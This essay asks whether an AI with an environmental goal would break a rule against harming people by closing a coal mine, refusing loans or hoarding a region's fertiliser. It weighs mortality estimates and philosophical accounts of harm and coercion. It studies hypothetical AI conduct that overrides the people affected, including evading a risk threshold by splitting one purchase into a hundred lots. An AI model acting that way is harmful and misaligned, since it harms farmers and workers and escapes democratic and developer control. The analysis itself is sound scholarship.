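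An AI that shrank one coal company would not cause harm on this scale. The comparison would be more relevant if the AI cut off a poor country's main export, because the government might pay for clinics with revenue from that export.

### Deaths from burning coal

Henneman, Choirat and colleagues (2023), in *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*, estimated how many deaths American coal power stations caused. They modelled how wind carried fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide emitted by 480 stations, then compared exposure in each postal area with the death records of people aged 65 and over. An additional microgram of these particles per cubic metre was associated with a 1.25% higher death rate, about twice the increase for fine particles in general.

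On this basis, coal power caused 460,000 deaths between 1999 and 2020. Annual deaths averaged more than 43,000 until 2007 and had fallen to 1,600 by 2020, as stations closed or installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke. The Keystone station in Pennsylvania caused about 640 deaths a year before it installed scrubbers in 2009–2010 and about 80 a year afterwards.

These numbers depend on the models. If coal particles are only as dangerous as other fine particles, the total falls to 200,000–240,000. A more detailed model of atmospheric chemistry gave 20,000 deaths for 2006, compared with 35,000 in the main analysis, but the two estimates were close for 2011. People in polluted areas may also differ from people elsewhere in ways the data do not record. However, Henneman and colleagues found that death rates fell most where coal pollution fell most, which is hard to explain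 by fixed differences between places. The study leaves out everyone under 65.

Closures and strikes provide more direct evidence. Joan Casey and colleagues (2018) studied births near eight coal and oil power stations that closed in California between 2001 and 2011. After a station closed, the share of babies born prematurely within 5 km of it fell by 1.9 percentage points, from about 7%. In 1967, copper workers in the American Southwest began a strike that shut smelters for more than eight months. C. Arden Pope and colleagues (2007) estimated that deaths in four states fell by 2.5% while the air was cleaner. That figure covers the whole population, including the strikers, who had lost their pay but could expect to get their jobs back.

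### One power station, deaths on both sides

Suppose an AI closes a coal power station that would otherwise have run for another ten years. The example makes these assumptions:

- 500 long-serving workers lose their jobs at the station and the mine that supplies it. Their normal death rate is 4 per 1,000 a year for the first five years and 8 per 1,000 for the next fifteen. Job loss raises it by 75% in the first period and 12.5% in the second.
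- Five million people buy power in the same market, and its price rises by 5% for ten years. About 20,000 of them die each winter, including 6,000 who heat their homes with electricity.
- The station's pollution kills 80 people a year, like Keystone's after the scrubbers, and clean power replaces it.

Then

deaths from lost jobs = 500 × (0.004 × 0.75 × 5 + 0.008 × 0.125 × 15) = 15

deaths from dearer power = 6,000 × 0.032 × 0.05 × 10 = 96

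deaths avoided = 80 × 10 = 800.

The figure 0.032 is Chirakijja and colleagues' estimate of how strongly winter deaths respond to the price of heating. Under these assumptions, closing the station saves about 690 lives on balance, but the result is very different under others.

| Station | Deaths caused by closure | Deaths avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 111 | 800 | 689 fewer deaths |
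| No scrubbers (640 deaths a year) | 111 | 6,400 | 6,289 fewer deaths |
| Very clean or remote (5 deaths a year) | 111 | 50 | 61 more deaths |
| Replacement power causes 90% as many pollution deaths | 111 | 80 | 31 more deaths |

With the other assumptions unchanged, closure saves lives if the station causes more than about 11 deaths a year. Since all American coal stations together caused about 1,600 deaths in 2020, many of them were probably below that level by then. The price of power matters more than the jobs because it affects many more people. The price would have to rise by about 40% to cancel the benefit of closing the station in the first row.

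Counting years of life gives the job losses more weight, because the workers are younger than most victims of pollution. If all 500 were 40 years old, they would lose 500–750 years of life in total. If each death from pollution or cold shortens a life by ten years, the threshold rises from 11 pollution deaths a year to about 16.

The example leaves out climate change, which would favour closure, and the effects on the rest of a mining town, which would count against it. It also suggests where an AI with an environmental goal would disagree with the station's neighbours. Scrubbers prevented seven-eighths of Keystone's deaths while it went on burning coal. They therefore remove most of the benefit that closing such a station would bring its neighbours, but almost none of the benefit for an AI that wants to stop mines from destroying forest.

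### Why some restrictions do much more harm than others

Sri Lanka has tried both narrow bans on farm chemicals and a sudden, sweeping one. In January 2020 President Gotabaya Rajapaksa promised to move the country's farms to organic fertiliser within a decade. Instead, as *The politics of glyphosate regulation* recounts, the cabinet banned imports of all chemical fertilisers and pesticides on 27 April 2021, and the ban took effect nine days later. Farmers could not get nearly enough organic fertiliser to replace the chemical fertiliser they had been using.

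Ted Nordhaus, who runs a research institute that favours intensive farming, and Saloni Shah reported in *Foreign Policy* in March 2022 that rice production had fallen by 20% in the first six months of Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban and that rice prices had risen by about 50%. The country had previously grown enough rice for itself, but it imported $450 million worth. The main rice harvest of early 2022 was more than a third smaller than the previous year's. The government had lifted most of the ban in November 2021, but that was too late for much of the crop, and fertiliser had become very expensive worldwide.

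The ban was one of several causes of the hardship that followed. Tax cuts and the loss of tourism in the pandemic had already damaged public finances, and in April 2022 the government stopped paying its foreign debts. Shortages of fuel and medicine make it very difficult to say how many deaths, if any, the ban caused.

Sri Lanka's earlier bans went much better. In 1995 and 1998 the country banned certain insecticides that people often used to kill themselves. *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning* found no obvious drop in the yields of rice, vegetables or other main crops afterwards. Farmers could protect their crops in other ways. The national suicide rate halved between 1995 and 2005, and the bans were probably a major reason.

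Substitutes protect customers, but they help nature only if they are cleaner than what they replace. If Calder Ridge's customers bought coal from another mine, their homes would stay warm, but nearly as much coal would burn. The Amazon soy moratorium avoided this trade-off because farmers could grow more soy on already cleared land.

The harm also depends on which goods become scarce. If an AI made tropical hardwood scarce, people would mostly go without furniture, but if it made heating or rice scarce, the most harm would fall on those who already spent much of their income on it. A subsidy for poor households' winter heating bills could prevent some of that harm, but the AI would have to pay for it or persuade a government to.

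Compensation often goes to the wrong people. If an AI bought Calder Ridge at a premium, the shareholders would profit and the miners would get nothing unless the AI chose to pay them. Sullivan and von Wachter put the average displaced worker's lost earnings at about $200,000, so full compensation for 500 workers would cost $100 million, and more after inflation. They calculate that lower earnings could account for 50–75% of the long-run increase in deaths, but warn that this does not prove money is the cause. Germany's coal phase-out supports workers from their late fifties until they can draw a pension. That is easier to arrange than a new career for a 40-year-old miner, but in Pennsylvania death rates rose most among the younger men.

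More warning would also reduce the harm, since miners could retrain and power companies could build replacement capacity before the mine closed. But an AI that announced its plans ten years ahead would give rival mines time to expand and legislators time to stop it.

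## Whether economic restriction breaks a rule against harming people

An AI that closed Calder Ridge's mines could reduce the harm to the miners with compensation and years of notice, but it probably could not remove it. Whether the AI would then have broken a rule against harming people depends on what its developers meant by harm. Philosophers have long argued about this for human owners, lenders and customers. Their arguments suggest four versions of the rule:

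- The force rule forbids using physical force against people.
- The rights rule forbids violating anyone's rights, including rights to property and under contracts.
- The foreseeable-harm rule forbids any act that the AI can foresee will cause someone serious harm.
- The control rule forbids taking away people's collective control over their own lives.

Three cases can test these rules. In the mine case, an AI holds 51% of the votes in Calder Ridge and closes a profitable mine to save a forest. In the loan case, an AI makes credit decisions for several large banks and turns down every coal company. In the fertiliser case, a farming region of two million people gets all its fertiliser through one port, and fertiliser runoff from the fields is killing a lake. An AI buys the whole year's supply at the port and locks it in a warehouse.

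The force rule permits all three, which is a good reason to think it is too weak. An AI could starve a town without breaking the rule, as long as it never touched anyone.

### Nozick's case for permission

Robert Nozick, who introduced the term "side constraint", thought that these constraints protect people from force, theft and fraud but give nobody a claim to a job or a loan. If Calder Ridge honours its miners' contracts and pensions, closing the mine takes nothing from them they had a right to keep. The closure may leave them with only bad options, but Nozick held that a choice among bad options is still voluntary if the people who narrowed the options acted within their rights. In one of his examples, 26 men agree on how they rank 26 women as marriage partners, and the women agree on how they rank the men. Once the others have paired off, the last two can only marry each other or stay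 single, but nobody has forced them to do either.

The other shareholders have a better complaint than the miners under the rights rule. They own 49% of a profitable business, and many legal systems let a minority sue a majority that runs a company for its own purposes. A broader complaint is that a vote on moral grounds amounts to a tax on the shareholders who are outvoted. Luigi Zingales, one of the economists behind the model of exit and voice, replies in ECGI's *The investor as citizen in a changing capitalist order* that blocking the vote would equally tax the majority who wanted to act on their morals, so there is no neutral position. That reply assumes the majority are people whose wishes count. If an AI holds the 51%, it is much less clear that anyone loses when the vote is blocked.

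In his 1969 essay "Coercion", Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal or expected course of events. A threat makes refusing worse than that course, and an offer makes accepting better than it. A bank's proposal to lend Calder Ridge $500 million only if the company closes a mine is an offer if the two have never dealt with each other. It becomes a threat if the bank has renewed the company's loans for decades, because the company could normally expect the money. Nozick's own example was a drug dealer who tells a regular customer that he will supply him today only if the customer beats somebody up. This is a threat, but the same proposal from a stranger would be an offer.

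Threatening not to renew a loan need not violate anyone's rights, since a bank usually has no duty to renew one. An AI that wanted to avoid coercion could refuse the loan whatever Calder Ridge did. It would then be making no threat, but the company would be worse off than if it could get the money by closing one mine.

### The only waterhole in a desert

Nozick set a limit on ownership that bears directly on the fertiliser case. Following John Locke, he held that nobody may take something unowned if this leaves others worse off than if it had stayed free for everyone to use. A person may therefore not take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The limit also covers purchases, so nobody may buy all the drinkable water either. It can even apply to an owner who has done nothing wrong, if every other waterhole dries up.

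The AI at the port has bought the only supply of fertiliser and will not sell it at any price, which is worse than charging a high one. Its best defence would be another of Nozick's examples, a medical researcher who invents a drug and sells it only on his own terms. Patients he turns away are no worse off than if he had never invented it. An AI that had manufactured the fertiliser could use the same defence, but the AI at the port bought fertiliser that other people had made and would have sold to the farmers.

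Nozick expected the limit to matter very rarely, because buying up a scarce good raises its price until the last of it is too expensive. That is a sensible prediction about a buyer who wants a profit, but an AI that wanted to keep fertiliser out of a lake might keep buying fertiliser until its money ran out.

The limit applies much less strongly in the other two cases. Calder Ridge's customers can usually buy coal elsewhere, and a company that cannot borrow is not in the same position as a traveller who cannot drink. But if refusing the loans left a town without heating in winter, its residents might be in a position like the traveller's.

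### Hale on property as coercion

Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, attacked the assumption behind Nozick's position half a century before Nozick defended it. Hale was reviewing a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to prevent private compulsion and otherwise mostly leave the economy alone. Hale replied that a government that protects property is already compelling people. Property law forbids a person without money to eat any food, because all of it belongs to somebody. Such a person cannot grow food either, because the land is also owned, and so must work on an employer's terms or starve.

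A farmer who walks past the AI's full warehouse is in a similar position. The police will stop anyone who breaks in, so the AI depends on physical force, though the state supplies it. Leaving the police out of the force rule would overlook what makes the AI's plan work, but counting them would mean the AI could hardly own anything.

Hale also rejected the usual ways of separating coercion from acceptable pressure. People usually call it a threat when someone demands money for not doing something harmful, and a promise when someone asks for money to do something helpful. But a driver who demands $1,000 to brake before hitting a pedestrian is asking for money to do something helpful, and we still call it a threat because the driver has a duty to brake. By the same reasoning, we would have to establish on other grounds whether the AI has a duty to sell fertiliser before we could call its refusal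 coercive.

Hale did not condemn an act by calling it coercive. He thought nearly all incomes came from coercion, including the wages that workers obtain by threatening to quit. A factory owner's power is limited because workers can refuse to work and customers can refuse to buy. An AI that wanted a mine closed or fertiliser unused would largely escape this limit, because it would not need miners or customers, so they would have nothing to bargain with.

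*Are Markets Coercive?*, an article published in May 2026, rejects both positions. If voluntary exchange is free of coercion by definition, calling something coercive only restates a judgement about rights. If all property is coercive, the term can't be used to distinguish the arrangements that deserve criticism. It proposes a graduated test instead. One natural way to grade the three cases is by what people can do if the AI refuses them. Calder Ridge can look for another lender, and a miner can look for another job, though perhaps a worse one. A farmer at planting time has no alternative.

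### Doing harm, allowing it and withdrawing aid

An AI that refused someone a loan might say that it had harmed nobody and only failed to help. Many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) explains that this is why it seems wrong to take one person's organs to save three others, but acceptable to leave one swimmer to drown to save three.

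Withdrawing help that is already in place is harder to classify. In an example from Jeff McMahan's "Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid" (1993), a person jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net underneath. If an enemy pulls the net away, he kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, he only lets the jumper die. Both move the net, but the firefighter is withdrawing help that he provided himself.

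But removing help that one provided oneself can still be killing. In another of McMahan's examples, a worker seals a cracked pipe that is leaking poison into a town's water, then comes back a year later and removes the seal. He kills the people who drink the water, because the protection was complete and needed nothing more from him.

On this account, a bank that declines to renew a loan is withdrawing its own continuing help, so it allows whatever follows. Demanding repayment before the loan is due would be closer to removing the seal.

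The mine case depends on the mine being profitable. An investor who stopped covering a mine's losses would only be withdrawing help. But a profitable mine pays its miners from its own earnings. Other people built it, and it would have kept running if the AI had never bought a share, so the AI is more like the enemy with the net than like the firefighter.

The comparison is closest in the fertiliser case. Others made and shipped the fertiliser and would have sold it to the farmers, but the AI took it away. Paying for it makes little difference, because someone who bought the net from the fire brigade while the jumper was in the air and removed it would still have killed the jumper.

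### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Another defence is that the AI does not intend the harm. According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, a harmful act can be permissible if the harm is a side effect rather than a means to the goal, and if the good is in proportion to the harm. In the usual illustration, one bomber destroys a weapons factory, knowing that people living nearby will die, and another kills the same number of people to frighten their government into surrendering. The doctrine condemns the second attack because only that one depends on the deaths, even if both attacks would shorten the war equally.

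One can test for this by asking whether the plan would still work if the harm did not occur. The forest would be just as safe if every miner found a better job the day after the mine closed. In the loan case, the AI does intend to make coal companies shrink, but it doesn't need their workers to become poorer. Even in the fertiliser case, the lake would recover just as well if food aid prevented hunger. The plan would fail the test if the AI were counting on hunger to drive farmers off the land.

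The doctrine is therefore lenient towards the case that looks worst. Philippa Foot described a related weakness in 1967. In her example, a large man is stuck in the only exit of a flooding cave, and the explorers trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. They could say that they intend only to clear the exit, and that the man's death is a side effect of blowing him to pieces. Foot thought this ridiculous, but there is still no agreed test for when a harm is too close to the plan to count as a side effect. An AI good at describing its own plans could probably present most of the harm it did as unintended.

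The requirement of proportion would not reliably stop an AI with an environmental goal either, because the AI would use its own values to weigh a living lake against the hunger of two million people. A rule that allows harmful side effects when the good is large enough also allows the trade-off between people's lives and nature that a side constraint is meant to prevent.

### Hussain on market vigilantes

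Waheed Hussain's 2012 article "Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?" raises a different objection, which can apply even when nobody loses much. A vigilante punishes criminals without authority. Hussain thought that people who use their buying power to change society can resemble vigilantes, because in a democracy citizens should settle matters of common concern as equals, after public argument. Hussain's example, as Hassoun describes it in *Consumption and Social Change*, is people who refuse to use nuclear power in order to make it too expensive to develop. In his view, they aren't entitled to stop it this way even if they are right about nuclear power. Part of the reason, which is close to Hale's point, is that the state's force backs everyone's market power, so anyone who uses that power to change society owes the public a justification.

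Hussain did allow such campaigns under six conditions, which Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, quote in full. A campaign must

1. leave everyone's basic liberties intact
2. pursue a reasonable idea of the common good
3. concern an issue that the formal democratic process has not already addressed
4. make its decisions in a representative and deliberative way
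5. produce standards and arguments that could become law
6. raise awareness of the issue and, if necessary, put it before the legislature.

He made an exception for very serious injustices. He also exempted ordinary shoppers who look only at price and quality, because markets need such choices to make people better off. Campaigners who pressure another country must respect that country's democratic process. British consumers, for example, may not insist on British labour standards in the Philippines.

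The Amazon soy moratorium was probably wrong by these conditions, because it restricted clearing more than Brazilian law did. The government agencies in its working group help it meet the fourth condition but not the third. The growers who opposed the moratorium made much the same objection as Hussain.

Fink and Schubert reply that Hussain gives too much weight to a buyer's motive. If a boycott violated a supplier's freedom of expression, the boycotter could, on Hussain's view, escape the six conditions by ceasing to care about anyone else and making the same purchases for selfish reasons. They also find a contradiction in his view. Hussain subjected practices that greatly change society to democratic requirements and exempted practices that greatly improve people's welfare, but he accepted that ordinary shopping does both. New towns and new kinds of work come largely from what people choose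 to buy. The same difficulty arises in the mine case, because closing a mine to save money changes a town as much as closing it to save a forest.

Hassoun would drop the democratic conditions but keep other moral limits. Under just institutions, people may generally buy what they like within the rules, and the state can correct the results with taxes or new laws. Where institutions are unjust, people may use their purchases to bring about change, provided the change is actually good and they don't just believe it is. Hassoun considers factories that close because consumers in rich countries demanded higher wages for the workers. The workers could fairly complain that they had no say. But rich consumers have the same power over them whenever fashions change, and Hassoun does not think that power is a reason to forbid all such pressure. She suggests, though, that consumers should perhaps not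 set standards so high that factories employing many poor people have to close.

*Ethical Consumerism* (MacDonald and Barry, 2018) defends market vigilantism, partly as a remedy for the failures of democratic politics. *Vigilantism in Moral Philosophy* (Ahmad, 2017), however, defines vigilantes as private citizens who engage in illegal coercion, which would exclude anyone who lawfully votes shares or refuses to lend.

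### An owner with no vote

Hussain's objection seems stronger against an AI than against a shopper. He wanted citizens to have an equal say, and an AI is not a citizen, so any influence it has over a country's coal industry is more than its share. A consumer boycott also succeeds only if many people join, which makes it a rough test of public support, while an AI with enough money does not need anyone to agree with it. Masconale and Sepe (2025), in *Economic and Political Objections to “Moral Capitalism”*, make a similar argument about human investors, warning that concentrated shareholder influence can bypass democratic processes.

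But charities and companies have no votes either, and few people think this alone makes their campaigns illegitimate. An AI that carries out the wishes of a fund's savers also has whatever standing the savers have. It could meet several of Hussain's conditions more easily than a human campaign could, by publishing its reasons and stopping as soon as a legislature decided the matter. The second condition, which requires a reasonable idea of the common good, would be the hardest to meet. Many citizens believe that nature is valuable in itself, so an AI's concern for a forest could belong to such an idea, but an idea that gave people no weight at all could not be reasonable.

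The control rule is meant to capture what is wrong with bypassing people in this way, but it is easy to make too broad. According to *Freedom and the Invisible Hand* (Franklin-Hall, 2025), Hussain later argued that the market economy itself draws people into patterns of activity that bypass their own judgement. If that counts as a loss of collective control, the rule would forbid ordinary commerce. Fuerstein, in *Contesting the Market*, adds that markets are hard to hold to account because, unlike politicians, they have no intentions. An AI owner might be better than a market in this respect, but only as long as its operators really can ask what it is trying to do and change its instructions.

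Under a narrower version of the rule, the test would be whether people can lawfully reverse the AI's action before it causes serious damage. If an AI closed one mine, the government could license another. Texas and the federal government have both acted against banks that restricted lending to energy companies, so politicians have ways to respond in the loan case, although responding would be harder if one AI decided for nearly every lender. The fertiliser case is different because crops need fertiliser at particular times, and Sri Lanka's government lifted its own ban too late. A government could seize the AI's warehouse faster than Sri Lanka lifted its ban, but perhaps not before the planting season had ended.

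### Why a ban on all foreseeable harm forbids almost everything

Almost any act will harm someone eventually, which is a problem for the foreseeable-harm rule, even though it looks like the safest of the four. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, argue that ordinary constraints on doing harm imply that we should try to do as little as possible. Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, illustrate this with a drive to the cinema. The drive slightly delays other people on the road, which changes when some of them conceive children and therefore which children are born. Those children will drive cars and have children of their own, so over the centuries the trip will lead to many fatal accidents and prevent many others.

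Someone who gives harms and benefits equal weight can ignore this, because the two should roughly cancel out. They do not cancel for someone who thinks it worse to do harm than to fail to help. Suppose a harm counts three times as much as a benefit of the same size, and the trip can be expected to cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000. Then

value of the trip = 1,000 − 3 × 1,000 = −2,000.

A person who stays at home also fails to prevent 1,000 deaths, but this only allows harm, which counts for less than causing it. By this reasoning, it is wrong to go to the cinema or do almost anything else. MacAskill and Mogensen do not want people to stay at home, and they think the most promising way to avoid this conclusion is to accept a very demanding duty to benefit people in the long run.

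Critics have looked for a less drastic reply. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* argues that we normally use a narrower idea of causing harm. We might blame an arms trader for a murder, but not every business in the supply chain that made it possible. D'Alessandro prefers the philosopher Charlotte Unruh's reply that if an act does not raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The drive to the cinema changes who will die in accidents, but nobody could have known beforehand whose risk it would raise.

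Unruh's reply would make the rule usable, and the rule would then forbid closing the mine, because the miners are identifiable people and losing their jobs raises their risk of an early death. In the earlier example of a coal power station, each worker's risk rose by about 3 percentage points over 20 years. A rule that subtracted the deaths caused from the deaths prevented would still allow that closure, but it would no longer be a side constraint.

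The rule also doesn't settle whether an AI that already controls a coal company should close its mine, because closing it harms the miners and keeping it open harms people who breathe the smoke from its coal. The AI could hand the decision back to the other shareholders, but it would have been better not to buy a controlling stake at all.

D'Alessandro points out that almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on any such chance would leave an AI unable to act. Developers could instead forbid only acts whose risk exceeds a threshold. But a threshold alone doesn't determine which of two forbidden acts is worse, and it matters a great deal that an AI forced to cause one or the other picks a thousand deaths over human extinction.

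A threshold can also be easy to evade. Suppose the rule forbids any purchase with more than a 1% chance of causing a death. The AI at the port divides its order into 100 lots, each with an independent 0.5% chance of doing so. Every purchase passes, yet

chance of at least one death = 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

The developers would have to apply the threshold to the whole plan, and then decide where one plan ends and another begins.

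### Why duty-based rules do not make an AI safe

D'Alessandro mainly argues that an AI could follow a respectable moral theory and still be very dangerous. The argument concerns deontological theories, which judge acts by duties and not only by their consequences. Many of these theories hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Every child will suffer some harm, and the good in a typical life may not outweigh the bad by enough to justify that harm. An AI that took this seriously could conclude that having children is wrong and that it would be best if people stopped.

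Such an AI would not necessarily attack anyone. Deontologists usually say that a duty not to kill governs each agent's own acts, so one may not kill one person to stop someone else from killing five. But the AI could try to persuade people to have no children. D'Alessandro mentions in a footnote that it might also acquire much of the world's vital resources by permissible means and refuse to sell them at affordable prices, making it too expensive to have children. This is the fertiliser case on a global scale, except that the AI would be acting to avoid harm, with no environmental goal. D'Alessandro writes that whether the AI's rules would allow this depends on how it understands harm and coercion.

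The rights rule has a similar problem. D'Alessandro notes that libertarian theories, which build on self-ownership and property, have long faced objections about monopolists who take all of a scarce vital resource. Many libertarians agree that property rights must give way in some such cases, but it is unclear which principle would prevent the catastrophes while keeping the rights strong. Nozick's waterhole example is one attempt at such a principle. He also left open whether side constraints may be violated to prevent a moral catastrophe, and an AI with an environmental goal might see mass extinction as one.

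D'Alessandro doubts that adding absolute safety rules to the moral ones would be a simple fix, because the two sets can conflict. If an AI believes it has a duty to prevent births and a safety rule forbids it from trying, nobody knows what it would do. In an online discussion, D'Alessandro agreed that powerful AI is prone to unpredictable "rules-lawyering", which in the fertiliser case might mean splitting one order into a hundred.

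D'Alessandro still thinks moral training is worthwhile, but would put safety first when the two conflict and the risks are catastrophic, partly because safety measures are usually reversible and human extinction is not. An AI with an environmental goal could use the same reasoning to justify closing a mine to save a species, since the mine could reopen later but extinction would be permanent. Developers who wanted the AI to prefer reversible acts would therefore have to specify whose losses count.

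### Verdicts on the three cases

These verdicts are for an AI that tells no lies and breaks no contracts. They are based on the narrower versions of the foreseeable-harm and control rules, and on a version of the rights rule that includes Nozick's limit on ownership.

| Rule | Closing a profitable mine by vote | Refusing loans to coal companies | Buying and withholding a region's fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
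| Force | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, although the police may have to guard the warehouse |
| Rights | Allowed towards the miners; doubtful towards the other shareholders | Allowed, even where the refusal is a threat | Probably forbidden, because the farmers have no other supply |
| Foreseeable harm | Forbidden, even if closure saves more lives than it costs | Forbidden if the AI can foresee closures that harm workers or customers; allowed if other lenders will step in | Forbidden |
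| Control | Allowed for one mine; doubtful for a whole country's mines | Allowed for a few banks; probably forbidden if one AI decides for nearly all of them | Forbidden, unless the government can release the fertiliser before planting ends |
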